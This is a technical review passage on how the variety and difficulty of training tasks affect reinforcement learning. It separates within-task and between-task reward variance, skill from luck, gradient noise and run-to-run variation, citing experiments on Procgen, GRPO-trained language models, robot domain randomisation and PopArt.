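In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 85 simulated environments, each a set of software tools for an area such as travel, finance or office work. They trained models on 50, 75 or all 85 environments, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with GRPO. Scores on a benchmark of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase in the number of environments. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which Xu and colleagues describe as diminishing returns.

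However, the first of these steps added 25 environments and the second only 10. If every environment were equally useful, the first increase would be 2.5 times the second, so returns are diminishing only if the ratio is higher than that. The amount of data probably differed too, because the full collection has 2,575 training examples, about 30 per environment, and a random selection of 50 environments would normally have fewer. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more data. The researchers also do not describe matching the difficulty of the three collections.

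Results for the full collection show how much each stage contributed to the benchmark score:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.75 | 23.25 | 18.33 | 28.38 |
| 4 billion | 33.50 | 44.25 | 41.38 | 48.50 |
| 8 billion | 41.25 | 46.50 | 44.35 | 49.00 |

Imitation produced more than half of the total improvement at every size. Extra environments may also have helped mainly through imitation, since the scaling experiment gives only the combined result.

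In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the number of environments using imitation alone, because repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning would have cost too much. Their models learned to operate simulated web applications by copying successful recordings of another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Spreading 3,000 recordings over 80 applications instead of 10 brought a modest improvement. Doubling the recordings to 6,000, still with 80 applications, brought a much larger one.

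Wang and colleagues write that more environments produce gains that more recordings alone cannot. Showing this would have required a model trained on 6,000 recordings from 10 applications, which they did not include. In their reinforcement learning experiment, they instead varied the number of tasks, training the same starting model with the same settings on 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 tasks. The largest set led to the highest score. This is evidence that more tasks help a model learn from reward, but it does not show whether the gain came from new applications or from new tasks in familiar ones.

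### More structure in each task

None of these experiments isolates complexity, which Powderworld varied. The closest is another experiment by Sancaktar and colleagues, who trained a model on 3,036 programming problems that were all easy, all medium or all hard. They sorted the problems by the share of 32 attempts in which a different model had solved them: 81% to 91% for easy problems, 41% to 59% for medium and 5% to 16% for hard.

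Training on easy problems produced quick early gains. Training on medium problems produced equal or better results overall, and better results on the medium and hard parts of the coding benchmark. When trained on hard problems, the model learned much more slowly and fell behind on coding but remained competitive on mathematics.

As with Sand-Pushing, the coding results were best in the middle of the range. The amount of data was the same each time, so it cannot explain the peak. Sancaktar and colleagues attribute the slow learning on hard problems to a shortage of successful attempts, which means missing rewards rather than noisy ones. Harder programming problems usually have more structure, so difficulty and complexity changed together here. The experiment suggests that richer individual tasks help up to a point, but it doesn't show whether that limit depends on the tasks' structure or on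 how rarely the model solves them.

### Why variety helps

Variety improves transfer partly because it stops agents from earning reward with memorised shortcuts. An agent that plays the same CoinRun level 20,000 times can learn a fixed sequence of moves that collects the coin as reliably as watching for obstacles does. Both methods earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the more general one. If every level is new, a memorised sequence fails on the next level, and only the general method keeps earning reward.

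Another CoinRun experiment fits this explanation. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels and made their behaviour more random, either by sometimes replacing the agent's chosen action or by rewarding PPO for keeping its policy unpredictable. Both changes improved test performance more than standard remedies for overfitting such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Random actions knock the character off any memorised course, so the agent has to respond to what it sees. The agents learned more slowly, and the researchers doubled the training time to 512 million steps. More randomness probably also made the rewards vary more between attempts at the same level, in which case transfer improved despite the extra variance.

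A model can also learn a shortcut that works for a whole kind of task. If it trains on unlimited sorting problems, it cannot memorise the answers, but it can learn a method that works only for sorting. This would explain why Zeng and colleagues found that adding environments helped, even though a single environment never runs out of problems.

The other reason is that varied training lets the model practise general skills in more settings. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems, each of which requires a method specific to that kind of problem and a general skill that many tasks share, such as keeping track of intermediate results. If all the problems are about sorting, the model practises both its sorting method and the general skill 1,000 times. If the problems are split equally among four kinds, it practises each specific method only 250 times, but it still practises the general skill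 1,000 times, across four settings. An unfamiliar kind of problem requires the general skill but none of the four methods, so the split shouldn't hurt performance there and may improve it.

The programming experiment with four kinds of problem roughly fits this pattern. The model trained on the mixture did better than the other model at mathematics but slightly worse at solving coding problems on the first try, the task closest to what the other model had practised. Shared skills could also explain why training scores rose in Procgen, since practice on one level would then help with the others.

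This explanation implies that variety should help less when tasks have little in common. Sancaktar and colleagues compared two training sets with the same mix of difficulty. One contained 1,012 hard problems, each with a medium and an easy version. The other contained unrelated problems and so had more variety. When training moved from easy problems to hard ones, the model trained on related problems solved more of the medium and hard problems in its training set. On separate benchmarks, it had at most a modest advantage.

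In the example with 1,000 problems, if the four kinds shared no skills, the model would practise each kind 250 times instead of 1,000. It would need four times as much training to learn each kind as well as before, even if the rewards were no more variable.

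## Reward variance within a task and between tasks

The second premise of the variance argument is that richer tasks raise the variance of reward. Testing this premise requires a more exact definition of reward variance, because an agent's rewards vary for several reasons and only some of them make learning harder.

### Splitting the total

Suppose the policy stays fixed and every attempt begins with a task *c* drawn from the task distribution. Let R be the return of the attempt. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the variance of R into two parts:

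Var(R) = E[ Var(R | *c*) ] + Var( E[R | *c*] )

The first term on the right is the *within-task reward variance*, which is the variance of the policy's rewards over repeated attempts at one task, averaged over tasks. The other term is the *between-task reward variance*, which is the variance, across tasks, of the policy's average reward on each task. Both depend on the policy as well as the tasks, so both change during training.

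On pass-or-fail tasks, where a success rate of *p* gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), the two terms add up to the following, with p̄ as the overall success rate:

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*) = (p̄ − E[*p*²]) + (E[*p*²] − p̄²) = p̄(1 − p̄)

The E[*p*²] terms cancel, so the total variance depends only on the overall success rate. For example, three pools of tasks that each have an overall success rate of 50% have the same total variance, but they can differ greatly in how much of it is within tasks and how much is between tasks.

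| Pool | Success rates | Within-task variance | Between-task variance | Total | Silent groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Even | 50% on every task | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| Mixed | 90% on half the tasks, 10% on the rest | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 43% |

In the mixed pool, the variance within each task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each task's average is 0.4 away from the overall average, so the variance between tasks is 0.4² = 0.16. The last column shows how often eight attempts at one task would all get the same reward.

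In the settled pool, the policy always gets the same result on a given task, so its rewards give no evidence about which actions to repeat. In the even pool, it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on every task. Both pools produce the same overall mixture of ones and zeros, so total reward variance cannot show whether a policy is able to learn.

The split also depends on what counts as one task. Here each level is a task, so differences between levels add to the between-task variance. They would add to the within-task variance if all of Sand-Pushing were treated as a single task. Separating the two variances requires repeated attempts at the same levels. The Powderworld agents trained on a new level in every episode, so even a full record of their training rewards would not be enough to separate them.

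### Skill and luck

Within-task variance is a better guide than total variance, but it can also mislead. The tasks in the even pool might be lotteries that pay out half the time whatever the agent does. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with two people who choose their own lottery numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but in a fair lottery both choices had the same expected reward, so there is nothing to learn from the win.

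They show that any return is the sum of three parts: the average return from the starting state, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of the environment's randomness (luck). After each action, luck is the value of the state that follows minus the average value of the states that could have followed. For a task with a single decision *a*, applying the law of total variance again splits the within-task variance in the same way:

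Var(R | *c*) = Var( E[R | *c*, *a*] ) + E[ Var(R | *c*, *a*) ]

The first term is the variance due to skill and the second is the variance due to luck. For example, suppose an agent can pull one of two levers and currently pulls each half the time. A single parameter controls the choice through a logistic function, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 0.5.

| Chance that left / right pays | Within-task variance | Due to skill | Due to luck | True gradient | Standard deviation of one gradient sample |
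|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The rewards vary equally in all three cases. When left is always rewarded and right never is, a single attempt gives the exact gradient. When left is rewarded 60% of the time and right 40%, the agent needs 96 attempts to reduce the standard error to half the size of the gradient. In the lottery, extra attempts only bring the estimate closer to zero.

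When a checker accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, rewards can vary within a task without giving the model anything to learn from. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker by a number J, the probability that it accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If it accepts 60% of both, J is zero and the rewards have a variance of 0.24, but the expected update is zero however many samples the algorithm takes. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with GRPO while corrupting the rewards to different degrees. Accuracy on held-out problems rose during training when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero.

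In their theory, noise that leaves J above zero slows learning but doesn't lower the model's final accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In the experiments by Rad and colleagues, models trained with J at 0.3 scored 16.0 or 14.6, depending on which kind of error was more common, compared with 20.8 for models trained with clean rewards. This fits the third premise, that training needs more samples when rewards are noisier.

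Another experiment in the survey reversed the rewards for some questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With 40% of questions reversed, a 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. With half of them reversed, it learned nothing. For any given policy, reversing a question's rewards changes its average reward from *p* to 1 − *p*, which reverses the direction of the updates but leaves the within-task variance unchanged.

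Several teams have seen models improve on MATH-500 after training on random rewards, which seems to contradict the lottery example. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as a fair coin toss that is independent of the response, and proves that the average GRPO advantage is then zero. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains of Qwen models to memorised test answers, and reports no meaningful improvement on a test without memorised answers. Chen and colleagues also found gains in other model families and doubt that memorisation explains them all. This dispute is about side effects of the training procedure. A coin toss contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement has to draw on what the model already knew.

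In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured skill and luck directly. They trained one language model to write system prompts, which are standing instructions, for a second model whose parameters stayed fixed. The system prompt is the action, and the randomness in the second model's responses is luck. Before training, they drew 16 system prompts and sampled 128 responses to each question under each prompt. On a set of tasks about following precise instructions, the variance between system prompts was larger than the variance due to the responses. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the variance due to the responses was much larger. Training then raised the reward on the instruction tasks and left it flat on AIME. When they trained on ten AIME problems one at a time, the reward rose most on those with the most variance between system prompts.

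They also found that averaging over more questions made the system prompts harder to tell apart, because instructions that help with one question may hurt with another. On AIME, the differences between system prompts shrank faster than the random variation in their scores, even when every question kept the same number of responses. A more diverse set of tasks can therefore weaken the learning signal without making rewards more variable.

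### Gradient noise and variation between runs

Researchers also use "variance" for the noise in a gradient estimate and for the spread of results between training runs, neither of which is a variance of reward.

| Quantity | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Within-task reward variance | Policy and task | Reward from one attempt to the next |
| Between-task reward variance | Policy | Average reward from one task to the next |
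| Gradient noise | Policy and batch size | Gradient estimate from one batch to the next |
| Variation between runs | Algorithm, settings and task distribution | Performance of the trained policy from one random seed to the next |

The third premise is about gradient noise. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal for each parameter as the size of its expected update, and the noise as the standard deviation of the update the algorithm computes from a sample. In the lever example, the noise ranged from 0 to 0.25 while the reward variance stayed the same.

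Within-task reward variance can shrink while the gradient estimate becomes noisier relative to the true gradient. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) studies simple control problems in which the only randomness comes from the starting state and the policy's own actions. It divides the variance of the gradient estimate, computed without a baseline, by the squared size of the true gradient. This ratio typically rose as the policy approached an optimum. In the paper's one-step system, the ratio grows in proportion to σ₀²/σ² when the spread of starting states, σ₀, is much larger than the spread of the policy's actions, σ. Halving σ therefore roughly quadruples the ratio. A smaller σ also makes attempts from the same starting state more alike, so within-task reward variance shrinks towards zero as the ratio grows.

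Gradient noise has its own split into two parts. Suppose a batch contains B attempts in total, with *m* attempts at each prompt. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that the covariance of the gradient estimate ĝ is

Cov(ĝ) = Σ_w / B + (*m* / B) Σ_b

where Σ_w measures how gradients differ between attempts at one prompt, and Σ_b measures how average gradients differ between prompts. This resembles the formula for rewards, but the quantities are different. In the settled pool, the between-task reward variance is 0.25, yet with an accurate baseline for each task every gradient is zero, and so is Σ_b. In the even pool, the between-task reward variance is zero, but Σ_b can be large if the tasks call for different changes to the policy. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which uses reward variance to choose training prompts, warns for the same reason that it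 is "not the full policy gradient".

Choi and colleagues checked the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing one attempt at each of B prompts with eight attempts at each of B/8 prompts. They used separately computed baselines so that baseline quality was the same in both batches. Using fewer prompts gave noisier gradients, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several subject areas than when they were all mathematics. This suggests that diverse tasks add gradient noise because they require different updates.

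Variation between training runs is even less directly related to reward variance, so a wide spread of final scores is not evidence of noisy rewards. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained the same agent with 40 random seeds on each of five simulated control tasks. On a walking task, most of the variation came from a few runs that failed early and never recovered. They traced these failures largely to excessively large values inside the policy network, which left its gradients close to zero. Fixes that included rescaling the network's internal features cut the average standard deviation across 21 tasks more than threefold, with no change to the rewards.

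Variation between runs makes small differences between training methods hard to trust. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives, with three runs each, on a measure of how far a model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. One objective scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the variation between runs exceeded the difference between the objectives. Frans and Isola averaged five runs per setting in Powderworld, which reduces this variation but does not remove it.

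Some apparent variation between training runs is measurement error. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) used 32 responses per prompt to list the prompts that a model rarely solves. Lists from separately trained models had an overlap of 0.751, where 1 means identical lists. Testing a single model twice gave an overlap of only 0.798, so about 81% of the disagreement between training runs would have appeared without any difference in training.

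### Why variance can be both harmful and necessary

Some researchers treat reward variance as an obstacle to learning. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a program that adjusts the settings of a mobile phone network and loses a point for every user with a slow connection. Demand changes with news events and traffic accidents, which the program cannot affect, so it needs many trials to learn what its settings do. By Chebyshev's inequality, Var(R)/(δε²) trials are enough to estimate a policy's average return to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the return has a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from changes in demand that are independent of the rest of the return. Then 500 trials are enough to estimate the average to within 2 points with at least 95% probability,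 or 100 trials if the program can subtract the effect of demand.

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) calls it a long-standing principle that learning requires rewards to vary across attempts. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use this principle to choose training levels. They score each level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, and call this score "learnability". It is highest at a success rate of 50% and zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. They train on the highest-scoring levels together with some random ones. In four environments, including simulated robot navigation, agents trained this way did better than agents trained with existing methods for choosing levels.

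The two views are compatible because they concern different parts of the variance. Changes in demand are luck if they happen during an episode, and they add to the between-task variance if they are fixed at the start. Either way, they don't help the program choose its settings. Rutherford and colleagues want levels where the agent's choices decide whether it succeeds. If a level has no randomness of its own, all of *p*(1 − *p*) is due to those choices, and a high score means the agent has something to learn from.

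On a lottery level, the same score would stay at its maximum of 0.25 however long the agent trained. Rutherford and colleagues justify the score as the chance of a success to learn from, *p*, multiplied by the room for improvement, 1 − *p*. That assumes the agent could eventually succeed every time, but an agent can't get better at a lottery. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes a similar problem with regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return. When randomness or hidden information keeps regret from falling further, regret no longer indicates that the agent can still learn.

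The second premise therefore needs to be narrowed to the claim that richer tasks increase the kinds of variation that hide the effects of the agent's actions. A rise in total reward variance does not show that they do.

Variation in the agent's other actions can also hide those effects. In an episode with many decisions, the return that follows one action depends on all the others too. An agent might blow the sand in the right direction at step 3 and spoil the attempt at step 40. The low return then counts against both actions, though only the second was a mistake. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (Cheng, Yan and Boots, 2019) uses the law of total variance to split the gradient noise at each step into the effects of what came before, the action at that step and everything afterwards. It shows that, for a common type of policy with little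 randomness left in its actions, the bounds on the last two parts grow at the same rate. Longer tasks can thus produce noisier gradients even in an environment without luck. This might help to explain why performance peaked in Sand-Pushing, with 64 decisions per episode, and not in Destroying, with five, although agents kept improving in Path-Building, which also has 64 decisions.

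## Between-task variance as noise

Differences in average reward between tasks do not help an agent choose an action, but they can add noise to its updates. A policy gradient algorithm compares each return with a baseline, and a baseline that is too high or too low for the current task adds random error to the gradient estimate. The amount of error depends on how the algorithm computes the baseline, so the third premise, that more variable rewards require more samples, can hold for one algorithm but not another on the same tasks.

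### How differences between tasks reach the gradient

Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode and currently picks left and right equally often. Left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. There are two equally common tasks, one of which adds D to the reward for either action. A single parameter again controls the choice through a logistic function, so ∇log π is +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The true gradient is 0.25 on both tasks.

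An algorithm with a separate baseline for each task subtracts 0.5 on the plain task and D + 0.5 on the bonus task. An algorithm with a shared baseline subtracts the overall average, 0.5 + D/2, on both tasks. If D is 10, the shared baseline is 5.5 and the possible gradient samples are as follows.

| Task | Action | Reward | Sample with a baseline per task | Sample with a shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
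| Plain | Left | 1 | 0.25 | −2.25 |
| Plain | Right | 0 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Bonus | Left | 11 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Bonus | Right | 10 | 0.25 | −2.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, so neither baseline biases the gradient. With a baseline per task, a single attempt gives the exact gradient. With a shared baseline, every sample is D/4 too high or too low, so the variance is D²/16. The mean of N samples then has a standard error of D/(4√N), which equals the gradient when N = D². With a bonus of D = 10, the standard error is still as large as the gradient after 100 attempts.

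On the plain task, the shared baseline gives left an advantage of −4.5 and right an advantage of −5.5, so the algorithm lowers the probability of whichever action the agent tried. It learns that left is better only because it lowers the probability of right slightly more, and that small difference takes many attempts to show. Between-task reward variance has become gradient noise between attempts at the same task, so drawing equal numbers of attempts from the two tasks would not reduce it.

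Singh and Zheng (2020), in *Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version of this result. Let Q be the expected return after an action on a particular task, V the value of the state on that task, and V̂ the critic's prediction. They approximate the variance of a gradient sample as

κ E[(Q − V̂)²] = κ E[(Q − V)²] + κ E[(V − V̂)²]

where κ is the average squared size of ∇log π. To get from the left side to the right, write Q − V̂ as (Q − V) + (V − V̂) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero, because Q − V averages to zero over the policy's actions and V − V̂ is the same for every action. The first term on the right is the part that remains even with a perfect critic, and the second is the cost of the critic's errors.

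In the example, κ is 0.25 and the shared baseline is off by D/2 on each task, so the critic-error term is 0.25 × D²/4 = D²/16, as before. The first term is 1/16 even though a perfect baseline leaves no noise, because the formula averages the squared samples without subtracting the squared gradient, which is also 1/16. The formula also assumes that the size of ∇log π is unrelated to the returns, which is true here but only roughly true in general.

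When the baseline is one number for all tasks, E[(V − V̂)²] in a one-decision problem like this equals the between-task reward variance. A better critic makes this error smaller. If the critic in the example predicted 90% of the variance between tasks, the agent would need 10 attempts instead of 100. The number of samples therefore depends on the differences between tasks that the critic fails to predict. It can't be predicted from total reward variance, which is 25.25 in this example with either baseline.

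### What a baseline can remove

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju et al., 2018) splits gradient noise into three terms by source. The state term is the variation in the average gradient across states. The action term, the only one in which the baseline appears, comes from trying a single action in each state. The trajectory term comes from seeing only one of the many ways an episode could continue after that action.

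The noise in the two-task example belongs to a different term depending on whether the state shows which task the agent is facing.

| Term | Task visible in the state | Task hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 0 |
| Action | D²/16 with a shared baseline, 0 with a baseline per task | 0 |
| Trajectory | 0 | D²/16 |

If the task is hidden, the bonus looks random, and no baseline computed from the state can remove it. But the algorithm can remove it by giving the critic information that the policy lacks. Singh and Zheng prove that a baseline may depend on the task even if the policy does not receive the task as input, because the task does not depend on the action. The agent uses the critic only during training, so the trained policy does not need the extra information.

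The state term is zero here because both tasks require the same change to the policy. If left were rewarded on one task and right on the other, the gradients would be +0.25 and −0.25. The state term would then be 1/16, and no baseline could reduce it.

Tucker and colleagues estimated the three terms while training simulated walking robots. The state term was small. Error in the learned value function mattered much more than any gain from an ideal action-dependent baseline, and a critic that accounted for the time left in the episode improved performance. Each robot trained on a single task, however, so the state term may not stay small when tasks vary. The results do suggest that critics are often inaccurate even on a single task.

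### Critics that separate levels

To find out whether a critic's errors matter across many levels of one game, Singh and Zheng first checked how much a state's value depends on the level. They trained an agent on CoinRun, froze all but the last layer of its critic, and fine-tuned that layer separately on each of 50 levels. The resulting values for the same screen fell into several clusters, which an ordinary critic did not capture, even with a memory of the episode so far.

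They therefore built a critic that makes several value predictions and weights each one based on the episode so far. The critic does not receive the level's identity. They trained PPO agents with and without this critic on 500 levels of each of ten Procgen games, for 200 million steps, and averaged the results over four runs.

| Game | Reward with ordinary critic | Reward with new critic |
|---|---|---|
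| CoinRun | 7.75 | 9.16 |
| CaveFlyer | 6.82 | 9.02 |
| FruitBot | 4.21 | 10.47 |
| BossFight | 10.33 | 10.75 |
| Jumper | 6.61 | 6.52 |

The new critic improved the final reward in all ten games except Jumper. When agents had to find objects in simulated rooms, it raised one algorithm's success rate from 31.8% to 36.5% and another's from 37.1% to 38.7%. An ordinary critic with a similar number of extra parameters gained little or nothing on Procgen, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

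These results fit the theory, but Singh and Zheng could not show directly that the new critic reduced the variance. They explain that a better agent reaches more parts of each level, which raises the variance again. They did find that the policy changed less with each update, as it should if the updates are less noisy. Another possible explanation is that training the new critic also gave the policy better features, since the two shared most of one network.

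### Other signs of noise on varied tasks

The Procgen paper tests averaging more directly, although with a different kind of algorithm, Rainbow, which learns to predict the value of each action and picks the one with the highest prediction. With its default settings, Rainbow barely learned to play. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the diversity of the levels was producing high-variance gradients, so they ran eight workers in parallel and averaged their gradients. They report that this "greatly improved performance".

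Averaging eight independent estimates divides their variance by eight, so the improvement supports the third premise. The improvement does not show where the noise came from, because averaging reduces every kind of sampling error, including luck and differences between states on the same level. The two-task example does not describe Rainbow exactly, because Rainbow has no policy gradient baseline. Rainbow did poorly in some games even with eight workers, and Cobbe and colleagues could not diagnose the cause.

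In *Divide-and-Conquer Reinforcement Learning*, Ghosh, Singh and colleagues (2017) instead reduced the variety of starting states that each policy faced. Their algorithm sorts the starting states into four groups by similarity and trains a separate local policy on each, penalizing each policy for differing too much from the others. Every 50 or 100 updates, it trains one central policy to imitate all four and restarts the local policies from the central one. For comparison, they trained a single policy with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, using the same total number of samples per update.

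| Task | Return with TRPO | Return with divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 0.5 | 55.3 |
| Throw a block into a box | 23.5 | 41.3 |
| Catch a ball | 6.6 | 48.9 |
| Walk to a target on four legs | 23.7 | 146.3 |
| Climb stairs on two legs | 563.7 | 1,137.6 |

TRPO could learn to pick up the block when it started within a 4-centimetre square, but not when it could start anywhere in a 30-centimetre square. TRPO eventually learned the four-legged task after 400 million samples, about ten times as many as divide-and-conquer needed.

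Ghosh and colleagues blame TRPO's failures on noisy gradients, but they did not measure the noise, and some of their results suggest other causes. In the walking task, the target is at a random point on a circle around the robot. By symmetry, an untrained robot should do about equally badly in every direction, so average rewards should barely differ between targets at first. A shared baseline would then add little noise. The more likely difficulty is that each target requires different movements.

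On the picking task, removing the penalty that kept the local policies similar cut the return from 55.3 to 16.9. The groups of starting states were the same, so giving each policy a narrower range of starting states was not enough by itself. The return also depended on the number of groups. It was 14.7 with two groups, 55.3 with four and 51.0 with eight. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a balance between reducing noise and sharing learning across similar starting states.

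### The cost of randomised physics

Robotics provides the clearest measurement of how much harder variety makes training. In *domain randomisation*, engineers vary a simulator's physics and appearance so that a policy trained in it will also work on a real machine. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used PPO to train a robot hand to turn a block to a series of target orientations. They varied properties such as friction, the block's weight and the strength of the joints between episodes, and added noise and delays.

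| | No randomisation | Full randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experience to reach the same performance | About 3 years | About 100 years |
| Training time | 1.5 hours | 50 hours |
| Median rotations in a row on the real hand | 0 | 13 |

Randomisation made the policy work on the real hand but required about 33 times as much experience. With a budget of three simulated years, the randomised policy would have looked much worse in simulation, and the researchers could have concluded that they had added too much variety. The fourth premise describes this kind of tradeoff, although the researchers did not test the partly trained policy on the real hand.

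For noise alone to explain the extra training, the variance of the gradient estimates would have to be about 33 times as high. But randomisation also makes the problem harder, because the policy has to work out the physics of each episode and adapt to it. Without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and reached the same performance. With randomisation, the policy with memory achieved about twice as many rotations in simulation as the one without, according to OpenAI's project summary, *Learning dexterity*. After this policy had handled the block for five seconds, its memory state could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

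The critic received inputs that the policy did not, including noise-free readings and the hand's joint angles, which should have reduced the critic's errors. Andrychowicz and colleagues did not measure how much of the extra training was due to noise, so the 33-fold increase reflects the effect of the variety as a whole.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) report in *Active Domain Randomization* that randomisation can produce "high-variance policies". The term refers to inconsistent behaviour in the trained policies rather than noise in the gradient, so this is not further support for the third premise. They attribute the inconsistency to drawing the simulator's settings uniformly, and found that agents generalised better when they trained more often on the most informative settings.

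### Does more variety keep adding noise?

Singh and Zheng found that reward variance can flatten as tasks get richer, although the second premise implies that it keeps growing. They trained ordinary PPO agents on different numbers of levels and measured the average squared advantage, which stands in for gradient noise in their formula, over the first five million steps. It rose with the number of levels at first, then began to flatten after around 1,000. They conclude that the first 500 to 1,000 levels contain most of the game's variety.

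The plateau comes later than expected from differences in reward alone, since even 100 random levels have about 99% of the generator's between-level variance on average. Critic error could explain the delay. With 100 levels, a critic can learn the value of each one separately, but with 1,000 it has to rely more on what the levels have in common. Adding levels beyond that makes values only slightly harder to predict. The agents' policies also differed, so critic error is only one possible explanation.

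For levels from one fixed generator, this is a strong objection to the idea that more levels must mean more noise. An agent trained on 10,000 levels should face little more noise than one trained on 1,000, and it may generalise much better. In Powderworld, however, Frans and Isola changed the generator itself by adding more shapes to each level, and the Procgen measurements don't show that noise would level off in that case.

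The Powderworld agent sees the whole grid, so its critic can in principle predict a different value for each level. This should be fairly easy in the Destroying task, because the number of empty cells at the start is a good predictor of the number at the end. That may be why a wider spread of rewards between levels did little harm to these agents.

In Sand-Pushing, the critic predicts how much sand the agent will get past the obstacles. The world models in the same paper made larger errors on new levels when there were more lines, and a critic may also make larger errors on crowded levels. If so, noise could have increased even if rewards did not become more variable. Frans and Isola do not report the critic's errors, so this explanation is a guess, but it is more plausible than reward variance alone.

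### A baseline for every prompt

Algorithms that compute a separate baseline for each task avoid most of this problem. GRPO, for instance, compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt. If every reward for one prompt rises by 10, the group mean also rises by 10 and the advantages stay the same.

The group mean has some error because it comes from a limited number of attempts. In the two-task example, the average of seven other attempts has a variance of 0.25/7, or about 0.036. This adds about 0.009 to the variance of each gradient sample, compared with 6.25 from the shared baseline when D is 10. The error from the group mean stays the same however much average rewards differ between tasks.

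For a language model trained with GRPO, differences in average reward between prompts add essentially no noise. If such a model stops improving on richer tasks, the cause must be something else, such as randomness in the rewards, a lack of successful attempts, or prompts that call for conflicting changes.

Many implementations of PPO normalise advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation, which can accidentally bring the problem back. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, point out that if the batch mixes tasks with high and low returns, good actions on a low-return task can get negative advantages. This is what happened to left on the plain task. An accurate critic would prevent it, since advantages would already average zero on every task.

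Corrado and colleagues compared the two ways of normalising on ten robot-arm tasks and found that normalising each task separately needed less data. Separate normalisation also gives every task's advantages the same spread, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from removing noise.

### Unequal reward scales

Tasks can also differ in the size of their rewards. Suppose the bonus task pays 10 for left and 0 for right, while the plain task still pays 1 and 0. With a baseline per task, every gradient sample is 2.5 on the bonus task and 0.25 on the plain task. The samples have no noise within either task, but the bonus task supplies 91% of the average update. More samples would not change this, because the average return depends mostly on the task with larger rewards. To give both tasks equal influence, the engineer has to rescale the rewards or the advantages.

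The stairs experiment may be an example. According to Ghosh and colleagues, low stairs gave a much stronger reward signal than high ones, so TRPO learned a long stride that worked well on low stairs but made the robot trip on high ones.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer et al., 2018) studied the problem by training one agent to play 57 Atari games, whose scores differ enormously in size. A common remedy is to clip every reward to a small range. This changes the goal, since an agent with clipped rewards may choose many small rewards over a few large ones. Clipping also leaves some imbalance, because returns still depend on how often a game gives rewards and how well the agent plays.

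PopArt instead adjusts to each game during training:

1. The critic has a separate output for each game.
2. The algorithm keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns in each game.
3. It uses these to put the returns and the critic's predictions on a common scale before computing the updates.
4. Whenever the mean or standard deviation changes, it adjusts the critic's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same.

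The policy does not receive the name of the game. Hessel and colleagues compared agents with and without PopArt on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is human performance.

| Median score over 57 games | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |

The games were the same in both rows and only the rewards changed. Using the original rewards reduced the agent to nearly random play in the median game without PopArt, but made little difference with it. This is the best evidence that differences in reward between tasks can stop an agent from learning even when the tasks are no more complex. But PopArt changes both the baseline and the scale, so these scores do not show how much of the drop in performance came from noise and how much from a few games dominating the updates.

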